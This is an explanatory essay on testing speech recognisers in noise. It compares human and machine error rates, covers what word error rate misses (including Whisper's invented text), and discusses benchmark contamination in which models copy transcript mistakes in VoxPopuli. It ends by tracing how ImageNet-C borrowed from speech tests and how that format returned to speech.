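Human listeners provide a baseline that does not depend on the state of technology. If they still hear a word correctly, the noise has not destroyed the information needed to recognise it. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected the comparisons available at the time. On newspaper sentences with car noise at 10 dB, listeners got about 1% of words wrong. A recogniser that adapted to the noise got 12.8% wrong, and without adaptation the rate was above 40%. Human errors rose from about 0.4% with better microphones to 0.8% with a cheap one, while the recogniser's rose from 6.6% with a close-talking microphone to about 24% with the cheap one.

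These human figures depend on the procedure. In the microphone test, individual listeners got 1.9% of words wrong on average, but a majority vote of three got 0.5% wrong. Lippmann used the vote for that test and individual averages for the car noise. The experimenters also corrected the spelling of names, which sometimes halved the human error rate. The machines also had an advantage, because Lippmann took the best recogniser for each test, and no single one could have matched all those scores. None of these effects comes close to explaining a tenfold gap.

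That gap has since closed or reversed in several tests. De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe short recordings at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB and ran recognisers on the same recordings. The table shows their word accuracies converted to error rates.

| | Clean | Noisy | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% | 9.5 points | 2.9 |
| Parakeet | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.0 points | 1.7 |
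| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 4.0 points | 3.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 25.9 points | 7.6 |

In noise, Whisper made fewer than half as many errors as people, but by the ratio it is slightly less robust. People had an error rate of 4.9% even on clean speech, which suggests that typing, memory and attention caused some of their errors. The recordings averaged 11 seconds and joined largely unrelated sentences, which made them hard to remember, although listeners could replay them.

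Other comparisons find that the best systems are close to people or ahead of them. A University of Zurich news article describes a study by Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff, who tested Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 against native British listeners in static and pub noise. The newest version of Whisper did better than the listeners, with one exception. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* grades recognisers as an audiologist would grade a patient, and places modern systems between normal and "mildly impaired".

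### What the word error rate misses

WER counts every wrong word equally. In a dictated message of eleven sentences, a WER of 9% could mean one misheard word in every eleven or one sentence missing from an otherwise perfect text. Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a dictation company, found that Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same WER on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, because Zoom Scribe left out 28% of the words and GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 1%. One person had read all these messages, and only 16 were whispered, but on whispered recordings of 107 other people the rates were 25.0% and 2.1%.

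Rare but important words barely affect the word error rate (WER). Deepgram's recogniser wrote 81.4% of the words in names correctly and 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so this difference added about 0.2 points to its WER.

The choice of reference transcript can also change which system scores best. The reader in this test sometimes repeated or corrected themselves, so Mansoor and colleagues scored each transcript against both the script and the words actually spoken. Against the script, Gemini's setting that removes such slips had a WER of 3.9%, compared with 6.9% for its default setting. Against the spoken words, the default setting did slightly better, with 3.7% compared with 4.6%.

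The most serious failure that WER can hide is fluent text that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for such text in Whisper's transcripts of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed 13,140 short segments in April 2023 and again in May, then checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than the real speech. In one segment, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". One transcript continued with text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other with text about dipping sticks in egg wash.

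The study confirmed that Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times Whisper transcribed the segment. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or relationship, or a false link to a website. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses probably explain part of the difference. Stretches without a voice took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the rest, and invention was more likely when they took up a larger share of the recording.

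If 1.4% of segments contain invented text, the WER hardly changes. The segments averaged about 14 words, so ten invented words in one segment out of 70 raise the WER by about one point, the same as mishearing one word in every hundred. A reader can often guess what a misheard word should have been, but an invented sentence about a patient's health looks like part of the record.

When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for 12 of them. Five other companies' recognisers invented none, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not show how often the others fail on other audio. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25.2 to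 35.5% of files that contained only noise. The problem may also spread through training data, since *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) lists several newer recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts, including a version of Parakeet.

WER cannot score recordings without speech, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Researchers instead count how often a recogniser writes anything. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). They also compiled a list of the phrases Whisper most often invents, which developers can use to detect invented text.

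This count should be paired with a measure of missed speech, because a program that never writes anything would score a perfect 0%. Developers can reduce invented text by first running a voice activity detector, a small program that discards audio it classifies as silence. But in Mansoor and colleagues' tests, such a detector raised Whisper's WER on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%.

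## Can a system pass a noise test without being robust?

A recogniser can pass a noise test without being robust if its developers trained it on the noises in the test, or if it has learned the test recordings and their transcripts. Aurora 2 guarded against the first problem by including four noises that were not in its training data. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the second.

### Training on the tested noises

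SPLICE, which learns corrections from pairs of clean and noisy recordings, shows how much a result can depend on the choice of noises. In 2001 Droppo and colleagues trained it on the four noises in Aurora 2's multi-condition training set, then used it to process the input to a recogniser trained on the same noisy speech. The table gives the change in the number of word errors, averaged over signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from 0 to 20 dB.

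| Noise | In the training data? | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban train | Yes | −35% |
| Crowd of talkers | Yes | +6% |
| Car | Yes | −36% |
| Exhibition hall | Yes | −25% |
| Restaurant | No | +6% |
| Street | No | +54% |
| Airport | No | +53% |
| Railway station | No | +16% |

Overall, SPLICE reduced errors by 23% in the seen noises but increased them by 31% in the unseen ones. Errors would have fallen by a third in a test with only trains and cars, and risen by half in a test with only streets and airports.

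The gap was much smaller with a recogniser trained on clean speech, because it did so badly in any noise that even ill-fitting corrections helped.

Droppo and colleagues proposed that a speech recognition service running on a server flag speech that fits none of its 20 stored combinations of noise and level. Developers would then mix the new noise into clean recordings and learn corrections for it. The score on seen noises is a fair forecast of how well such a service will eventually work, but not of how well it will work for the first callers from a new place.

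In 2005 Droppo and Acero, in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*, changed what the corrections learn. The original SPLICE tries to reproduce the clean speech. The new version needs no clean recordings and instead adjusts the corrections to maximise

F = Σᵣ ln [ p(Xᵣ, wᵣ) / Σ_w p(Xᵣ, w) ]

Here Xᵣ is the corrected features of training utterance r, and wᵣ is its true transcript. The sum in the denominator runs over all the recogniser's candidate transcripts. F rises when the true transcript becomes more probable relative to the other candidates, so training pushes the corrections towards fewer word errors in the four training noises. The table gives the resulting word error rates (WERs).

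| | Seen noises | Unseen noises |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 7.16% | 7.38% |
| Best result with corrections | 6.37%, after three rounds of training | 7.21%, after one round |
| Errors removed | 11% | 2.3% |

Both best results came from the largest version, which had more than twice as many adjustable numbers as the recogniser itself. Droppo and Acero found the best round by comparing test scores, so 2.3% is an upper limit on what a developer could have expected. A developer who could test only on the four seen noises would have stopped after three rounds, when scores on unseen noise were already getting worse. After four rounds, most versions did worse on unseen noise than the recogniser without corrections.

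An average over all the noises can hide a loss in unseen noise. If the error rate in seen noise falls from 7.16% to 6.37% while the rate in unseen noise rises from 7.38% to 7.53%, the average of the two still improves, from 7.27% to 6.95%. Droppo and Acero warned that large gains in anticipated noises can "swamp small losses in unanticipated noises". Aurora 2's unseen noises may also be easier than those in real use, because their long-term spectra are similar to those of the training noises.

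Aurora 4, the newspaper-reading test, has no unseen noises for a recogniser trained on its multi-condition set. The test uses the same six noises at somewhat higher levels, and about half of its noisy utterances fall within the range of SNRs already covered in training. The 2013 neural network's 13.4% WER, for example, shows how well it coped with stronger versions of familiar noises, but is weak evidence of how it would cope with a noise absent from its training.

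How much this overlap improves a score depends on the method. When Vincent and colleagues left one of CHiME-3's four places out of the training data, a neural network's WER in that place rose by 0.5 to 2.7 points, a modest loss compared with SPLICE's on unseen noise.

### Copying the test's mistakes

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (August 2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues tested 11 openly available recognisers for benchmark optimisation, which they define as a better score that comes from a model's reliance on quirks of the test and not from better transcription. They extended the earlier checks by Ayllon and colleagues on VoxPopuli, the collection of European Parliament speeches, and added newly recorded speech as a control.

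Each probe looks at places where a recogniser could not have reached the official transcript from the audio alone. The first uses errors in the transcripts. The researchers ran four recognisers that made few errors in individual speech sounds and marked each place where all four differed from the official text in the same way. To score one of the four, they used only the places where the other three agreed. This gave 1,113 suspected mistakes, covering about 3% of the words and 745 test clips (40%). Human annotators had also corrected 93% of these suspected mistakes.

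For the control, the researchers used VoxPopuli's original procedure to collect European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended. The first two columns of the table show how often each model wrote the mistaken text instead of what the speaker said. The last two show the results when the researchers cut the VoxPopuli clip to the few words around the mistake, or added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of the whole clip.

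| Model | VoxPopuli | New Parliament recordings | VoxPopuli, cut short | VoxPopuli, conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Granite Speech | 21% | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 17% | 12% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
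| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 13% | 5% | 3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 7% | 5% | 2% |

The six models at the top of the table also have the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. All the others are at 6.5% or above. Copying mistakes in the official text could account for a good part of that gap. If 3% of the words in the official text are wrong, a perfect transcriber would have a WER of about 3%. Copying 30% of the mistakes would lower a model's WER by about 0.9 points, and copying 2% would lower it by less than 0.1.

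In the second column, every model matched the mistakes in the June 2026 transcripts in 7 to 19% of cases, although none can have learned those transcripts. Some matches probably arise because the model and the transcriber tidied up speech in the same way, or because the panel was wrong. Cohere's rate on VoxPopuli is 18 points above its rate on the new recordings, which is hard to explain without something specific to VoxPopuli. Phi-4's two rates are equal, which fits a general tendency to write parliamentary speech in the official style.

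Lebryk and most of the other researchers work for Hume AI, which develops voice models and publishes its own test on unreleased recordings. The company therefore stands to gain if developers trust public tests less. But none of the 11 models is Hume AI's, and the researchers published their code. People had also corrected VoxPopuli's transcripts for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. When those corrections were used for scoring, the copying rates ranged from 52% for Cohere to 7% for Kimi-Audio, and the models ranked in nearly the same order.

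### Silenced numbers and spelling

For the second probe, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number in a recording, along with 120 milliseconds on each side, and checked whether the model transcribed it anyway. They chose numbers because these can seldom be guessed from the rest of a sentence. In one VoxPopuli clip about a draft budget, a model transcribed the year 2011 even though the researchers had silenced it.

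On LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, some of the highest-scoring models restored 30 to 40% of the silenced numbers. On VoxPopuli the rates were lower, and only Cohere's was clearly lower on new recordings than on old ones, at 7% compared with 19%. Most of the other models' rates differed by only a few points between old and new recordings. This is weaker evidence than the copied mistakes because there were so few numbers to test.

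A recogniser might also guess a number from the wording. To allow for that, the researchers compared how probable the model found the number given the recording x, with the number silenced, and given complete silence x₀:

audio lift = [ log p(number | x) − log p(number | x₀) ] / number of characters

Cohere's average was 1.52 on real VoxPopuli clips, which makes a correct four-character number about 440 times as probable as it was with silence. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, the average was 0.54, which makes the number only about nine times as probable. The words were identical, so something in the original sound had helped the model. The synthetic voice itself probably did not cause the drop, because Whisper's average rose with it, from 0.70 to 1.01.

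The third probe uses pairs of spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli always writes "Mr" and LibriSpeech writes "Mister", while some LibriSpeech transcripts have "any one" and others "anyone". The researchers measured how often a model matched the official spelling for each variant, and scored it by the lower of the two rates. A model that always uses one spelling scores 0%, and one that picks at random scores at most 50%.

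Six of the 11 models were significantly above 50% for "Mr" and "Mister", and eight were above it for "any one" and "anyone". Both spellings in each pair are correct, and a good transcriber might reasonably choose different spellings for a novel and a parliamentary record. The second result is more telling because the spelling of "anyone" varies within a single collection of audiobooks.

### How a model can override what it hears

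Current recognisers process a whole recording before they write its first word. They have access to information about the voice, the room and the microphone as well as the words, and training can teach them to associate a certain sound with a certain style of transcript.

VoxPopuli's transcribers often left out an opening "Thank you" before "Mr President". In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird compare how all 11 models they tested transcribed one such clip. Six models left out the "Thank you" on the original recording, and five still did when a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice read the sentence. Only Phi-4 left it out when the copied voice belonged to someone recorded after the models' training, and no model left it out when the voice was generic.

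The models that omit the courtesy phrase can still detect it. Across a set of such clips, Parakeet never transcribed the phrase from the full recording but always did when given only the opening. Phi-4 never included it when transcribing the full recording in English, but did in 61% of cases when the researchers asked for a Spanish translation of the same audio.

Other recordings could also trigger the behaviour. Lebryk and colleagues added eight seconds of either VoxPopuli or ordinary conversation to the end of synthetic speech in the voices of new Parliament speakers. The rate of copied mistakes was higher with VoxPopuli, by 10 points for Phi-4, 9 for Canary-Qwen and 7 for Cohere and Higgs.

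They then looked for the switch inside the networks. They played 22 new recordings twice, once followed by VoxPopuli speech and once by an audiobook, and averaged the difference in the network's internal values during the shared part. Removing this difference from a single layer changed 88% of Cohere's copied mistakes, 95% of Parakeet's and 93% of Canary-Qwen's to what the speaker had said. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The method worked only partly for Granite and not at all for Phi-4, and it garbled Higgs's output.

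In the models where it worked, the WER rose against the official transcripts but fell by 25 to 40% against the corrected ones. The models' benchmark scores therefore got worse even though they were transcribing these clips more accurately.

### Why adding noise does not help

Many noise tests, including *Speech Robust Bench*, add noise to recordings from older public collections. These tests therefore have the same speakers, rooms, sentences and transcription errors as the originals. Noise weak enough to leave the words audible may also leave the sound of the old recordings recognisable.

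Lebryk and colleagues repeated the mistaken-transcript probe with random noise at an SNR of 10 dB, and separately with the reverberation of a real room. Cohere copied 29% of the mistakes on the unaltered audio, 29% in noise and 26% with reverberation. Granite and Phi-4 also kept copying in both conditions. Noise cut the rate from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen, from 17% to 4% for Parakeet and from 20% to 7% for Higgs. The reverberation results are harder to interpret because reverberation raised some models' overall error rates.

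Noise can therefore distort a comparison in two directions. A model like Cohere keeps its unearned advantage in the noisy version of the test. A model like Canary-Qwen loses it, which adds about 0.6 points to its WER if 3% of the words in the official text are wrong. Scoring robustness by the rise in WER from clean to noisy speech would count those 0.6 points as damage from noise, although the model had only stopped copying the errors in the official text.

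### Leaked speakers

In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, 40% of the speakers in the test data also appear in the training data. The test is therefore a poor measure of how a recogniser trained on this version handles new speakers.

The evidence suggests that the overlap did not cause the copying. The models with high copying rates copied 22% of the mistakes in clips from overlapping speakers and 26% in clips from the others. Lebryk and colleagues could not establish the cause because few developers publish their training data. A model may have trained on the test clips themselves, or developers may have kept whichever version scored best on the benchmark. The models that copied most had generally trained on less than a million hours of audio, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR, but the models also differ in many other ways.

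### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to keep some noises out of the training data, since organisers of an artificial test need only a few more recordings of noise. The held-out noises have to differ in kind from the training noises, but most of Aurora 2's did not. They also stop being unseen once researchers publish results on them and use those results to choose between methods. Holding out noises also doesn't address copied transcripts if the speech comes from an old collection.

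Newly collected speech deals with both problems for a while. Someone has to record or find it and check the transcripts, and those for the June 2026 Parliament recordings had the same kinds of mistakes as VoxPopuli's, including missing courtesies. Scores on new recordings aren't comparable with older published scores, because the speakers and topics have changed. The recordings are new only to models trained before their release, so organisers have to keep collecting more.

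Private test sets stay useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of 86 recognisers on Hugging Face. In May 2026 its organisers added 11 private sets, about 30 hours of read and conversational English in five accents, from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the organisers run the tests themselves and publish only averages over several sets, so that developers can't tune a model to one supplier or accent. The averages also hide which accent a model fails on, which a buyer may need to know.

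Wei Chu, a researcher, objected in a comment on the announcement that both suppliers also sell speech data to developers for training. The organisers had asked the companies not to sell these particular recordings, but conceded that a model trained on similar ones could have an advantage. Partly for that reason, they left the private sets out of the default average, so the headline ranking is still based on public data. In November, Bezzam (2026) announced more accents in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. The 11 original sets were not designed to test recognition in noise, and the organisers said in May that they were still looking into noisy conditions.

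The ranking now also has a page on benchmark fitting, which shows how often each model reproduces the mistakes in VoxPopuli's transcripts and how closely it matches each collection's spelling. These checks take little work because the scripts are public, but they depend on mistakes and variant spellings in the official transcripts. On a collection with accurate transcripts and uniform spelling, neither measure could distinguish a recogniser that had memorised the text from one that had transcribed the audio.

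## What did image recognition take from speech?

Image researchers took one technique from speech recognition, histogram equalisation, and an argument that everyday corruptions deserve study alongside attacks. The 2019 paper on ImageNet-C contains both. ImageNet-C also looks much like the Aurora tests, though its makers don't say they copied the design. Image researchers later ran into several problems that speech researchers had already met, and by 2024 speech researchers were borrowing ImageNet-C's format.

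### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. They wrote programs that damage a photograph in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 damaged versions of every picture. Some are barely noticeable and some nearly hide the object. Where they could, they also varied the damage within a level, so that no two pictures have the same fog.

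| Group | Corruptions in the test | Spare corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The four spare corruptions let developers choose between versions of a classifier without looking at the test. An early version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, barred training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version asks researchers to state whether they did so and discourages it, because it would make a classifier look more robust than it is. Both versions allow other training data. The 2019 version explicitly allows uniform noise, although this looks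 much like the Gaussian noise in the test.

A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how often a classifier's prediction changes across a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, such as a photograph that slowly tilts or grows. Aurora did not measure this. When the picture changed scale, the top prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

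### What came from speech and what only looks like it

The table sets the main choices beside those of Aurora 2.

| | Aurora 2 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean material | Strings of English digits | Photographs of objects |
| Distortions | Eight noises and a changed telephone filter | 15 corruptions |
| Strength | Six signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) | Five severities, set separately for each corruption |
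| Training data | Two official sets, one containing four of the noises | Researchers' choice |
| Kept out of training | Four noises | All 15 corruptions, if researchers follow the advice |
| What contestants change | The front end | The whole classifier |

Hendrycks and Dietterich credit speech researchers with concentrating on common corruptions. They cite the Aurora 2 and Aurora 5 papers as sources of noisy test audio, without describing either test, and work that found convolutional networks, which scan an input with small filters, more robust to noise than networks without them. They credit speech research with no other part of the design. The graded severity levels, the held-out distortions and the comparison with a fixed baseline all have precedents in Aurora, but they are also fairly obvious choices. Experiments on human vision had long measured how accuracy falls as image quality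 declines, so speech was not the only possible model for the severity levels.

Two of the differences affect what the scores mean. Car noise and train noise at 10 dB have the same power relative to the speech, but level three of fog and level three of JPEG compression share no unit, so the image test needs AlexNet's errors as a baseline. Aurora 2 also had paired training sets, which made it possible to measure how much training on noise helps. ImageNet-C can't measure this because it has no official corrupted training set.

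### Equalising the histogram

Histogram equalisation goes further than the mean and variance normalisation used in speech. It replaces each feature value with the value that has the same rank in a reference distribution, usually that of clean speech. If a recorded value is higher than 30% of the values in the utterance, it becomes the value that is higher than 30% of those in clean speech.

The distortion equation shows why this should help. Suppose the clean log powers in a band are 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, and steady noise is at 20. The recorded values are then 20.01, 20.69, 25.01, 30.00 and 35.00. Subtracting the average leaves the two quietest sounds only 0.68 apart instead of 5. But the noise has not changed the order of the values, so replacing each one with the clean value of the same rank restores all five exactly. Real noise fluctuates, which shuffles the ranks of the quiet sounds,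 so the method recovers only part of what was lost.

For photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich used contrast limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE), a version that image-processing researchers had published in 1987. It spreads out the brightness values within each small area of the picture, with a cap that stops it from amplifying faint noise in flat areas such as sky. Speech research had supplied the evidence that standardising an input could make a recogniser more robust.

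They trained an already trained ResNet-50 for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on equalised pictures, then tested it on equalised pictures. Its mean corruption error (mCE), on which AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better, fell from 76.7 to 74.5. Its error on undamaged photographs also fell slightly, from 23.87% to 23.55%. The extra training may account for some of this small gain, because the comparison is with the original network and not with one trained for five more epochs on ordinary pictures.

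Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried removing the noise. They used non-local means, which averages similar-looking patches of a picture, and set its strength from a separate estimate of the noise. This raised the mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the denoiser wiped out fine detail even in pictures without noise, so that any gains on noisy pictures were lost on the rest. Only three of the 15 corruptions are noise, so it could help with few of them and harm the others. They also don't describe retraining the network on denoised pictures, whereas they tested the equalised pictures on a network trained on similar ones. Speech researchers had already learned to process training and test data in the same way, and in 2013 a neural network trained on noisy speech also did worse on noisy recordings after enhancement.

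The table shows that equalisation was a modest improvement by the standards of the paper.

| Classifier | mCE |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, denoised pictures | 82.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, equalised pictures | 74.5 |
| Multigrid network, which processes several scales at once | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary and restyled pictures | 69.3 |
| ResNeXt-50, a later design | 68.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, a larger version | 62.2 |

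The restyled pictures are photographs redrawn in the style of other images, which discourages a network from relying on texture. Larger networks did better, and networks that had been shrunk did worse.

### Did image researchers meet the same problems?

Training on one kind of noise was even less useful for images than SPLICE's learned corrections had been for speech. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted pictures from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. A network trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, beat people at recognising objects in that noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, got only about 6% right on uniform noise, no better than guessing, though the two noises look much alike to people.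 An earlier paper from the same group, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), had reported the same failure in the other direction in preliminary experiments.

By contrast, the Aurora 2 recogniser trained on four noises did only slightly worse on the four others. The difference is probably largely because Aurora's training set mixed several noises and its unseen noises sounded like the seen ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study of blur whose results were closer to the speech researchers' worry about overly broad models. Training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types, and training on several could slightly reduce its accuracy.

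Later work found a kind of noise training that carried over better. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports that properly tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise generalises "surprisingly well" to unseen corruptions. With ResNet-50, it matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. However, ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, as well as shot noise, which resembles speckle noise because both grow stronger in brighter areas. Some of the gain therefore came from training on noise that was the same as, or similar to, noise in the test.

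Developers often alter training pictures at random, a practice called augmentation, and several new augmentations had produced large gains on ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether those gains depended on how closely the augmentations resembled the test's corruptions. They represented each augmentation and corruption as a point in a space where similar-looking changes lie close together. Classifiers did better on corruptions that were closer to the augmentations used in training. The recent augmentations helped much less on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

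This is the seen-noise problem from Aurora 2, and here the measure of similarity worked. Vincent and colleagues had found no such relationship on CHiME-3, perhaps because the background sounds in its four public places were similar enough that other differences mattered more.

Results on artificial and natural changes also agreed less in images than in speech. In speech, most methods that reduced errors on artificial mixtures also did so on real noisy recordings. In images, Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and to ImageNetV2. But ImageNetV2 tests recognisers on newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object, not on real fog or camera noise, whereas CHiME-3 tests them on real street noise. The finding is therefore closer to showing that a speech recogniser's robustness to noise only weakly predicts its accuracy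 with new speakers.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had treated such changes as a separate kind of robustness from the start. In an appendix to the ImageNet-C paper, they trained classifiers to recognise 25 broad types, such as birds, from some subtypes and then tested them on others. A network might have to classify a bluejay as a bird without having seen a bluejay. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the unfamiliar subtypes, and each network's drop was about what its accuracy on the familiar subtypes would predict.

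### When the test corruptions entered the training data

ImageNet-C was designed for classifiers trained on fairly clean photographs. Developers now train on pictures collected from the web, some of which are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, one such collection, and easily found pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Current classifiers lose little accuracy as ImageNet-C's corruptions become more severe, but their scores don't reveal whether they can cope with unfamiliar damage or have seen this damage in training.

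The researchers' replacement uses six distortions that they thought were unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, which produced more than 130,000 pictures. To check that the test was solvable, they trained one large classifier directly on the distortions. The table gives the percentage of pictures it classified correctly.

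| Distortion | Before training on it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Training a network on the distortions separates the two kinds of harm that noise does to speech. The gain from training roughly measures mismatch, and the remaining errors reflect at most the information that the distortion destroyed. Mismatch accounts for most of the harm from every distortion. The trained network may have used tricks specific to these distortions, as Li, Klein and colleagues point out, so ordinary classifiers should not be expected to match its accuracy.

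The researchers also tested 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. In 2018, people had beaten three well-known networks on almost every distortion. Now the best classifiers roughly matched the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on stickers, shapes and checkerboards. People still beat every classifier at the strongest level of vertical lines. The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because the researchers picked the best of 58 classifiers but the best of only 19 people. However, the classifiers' lead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards is probably too large for this selection to explain.

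As of 2025, ImageNet-C no longer tests how classifiers trained on web images handle unfamiliar distortions, because they have already seen distortions such as blur in training. It can still show whether a classifier works on blurred or compressed pictures, which is useful to someone choosing a classifier for a cheap camera. LAION-C tests unfamiliar distortions, but almost nobody will encounter them in practice.

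### The format returns to speech

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah and colleagues openly take their approach from vision. They call the image benchmarks invaluable because everyone can compare results on one broad set of conditions, and they follow ImageNet-C in dividing each error score by a measure of difficulty. In their view, the earlier speech benchmarks that covered many distortions are too simple for modern recognisers.

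The benchmark has 114 conditions. Many alter clean audiobooks and talks, for example with recorded noise at 10 to 40 dB, echo, phone-style filtering or pitch changes. Others use real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, or speech from a synthetic voice. Unlike ImageNet-C, the benchmark also includes adversarial attacks, which search for the added sound that does the most damage to a particular recogniser.

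The table shows four English recognisers. All columns except the first and last give the rise in word error rate (WER) after adjustment for difficulty, so lower is better. The overall score is the equally weighted average of nine categories.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | Recorded noise | Special effects | Echo and rooms | Overall | Rise in WER under tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 53.6 points |
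| Parakeet 1.1B (RNN-T) | 5.9% | 4.2 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 69.1 points |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 17.5 | 61.7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 24.1 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 31.1 points |

Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, and Whisper ranked tenth. Here Whisper was the more robust of the two, mainly because Canary did badly with echo, real room acoustics and changes of speed and pitch. They were close in recorded noise. The overall scores are of little help to someone who needs a recogniser for a noisy street, with a microphone near the mouth, because recorded noise makes up only a ninth of them. Meetings and dinner parties dominate the scores and account for about two thirds of Whisper's total.

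The last column supports Hendrycks and Dietterich's decision to separate common corruptions from attacks. The wav2vec 2.0 model was the most robust of the four to attacks tailored to it and the least robust to everything else.

One category can also decide a ranking. Canary had the worst overall score of six recognisers on Spanish, 120.3, because its word error rate on accented speech rose by 205 points. The word error rate can exceed 100% only if the recogniser inserts words, so much of this increase must have come from words nobody spoke. Without the accent category, Canary's average drops to 23.7, the second best after Whisper large-v2.

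Larger recognisers were generally more robust than smaller ones, while the amount of training data made little difference. This can be consistent with the view of Whisper's developers, who credited broad training data, because they stressed variety and the comparison counts hours of audio across unrelated models. For example, wav2vec 2.0 had first learned from 60,000 hours of speech without becoming robust. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced WildASR, which uses only real human speech in four languages and separates the effects of environment, speaker group and language.

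### Corrupted LibriSpeech

LibriSpeech-C follows the naming pattern of ImageNet-C, but the paper that describes it does not cite ImageNet-C. In *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech*, Lin, Huang and Lee (2024) added ten noises to the LibriSpeech test audiobooks, including an air conditioner, a vacuum cleaner, munching and neighbours. They added each noise at only one strength, an SNR of 5 dB, whereas Aurora 2 and ImageNet-C use several.

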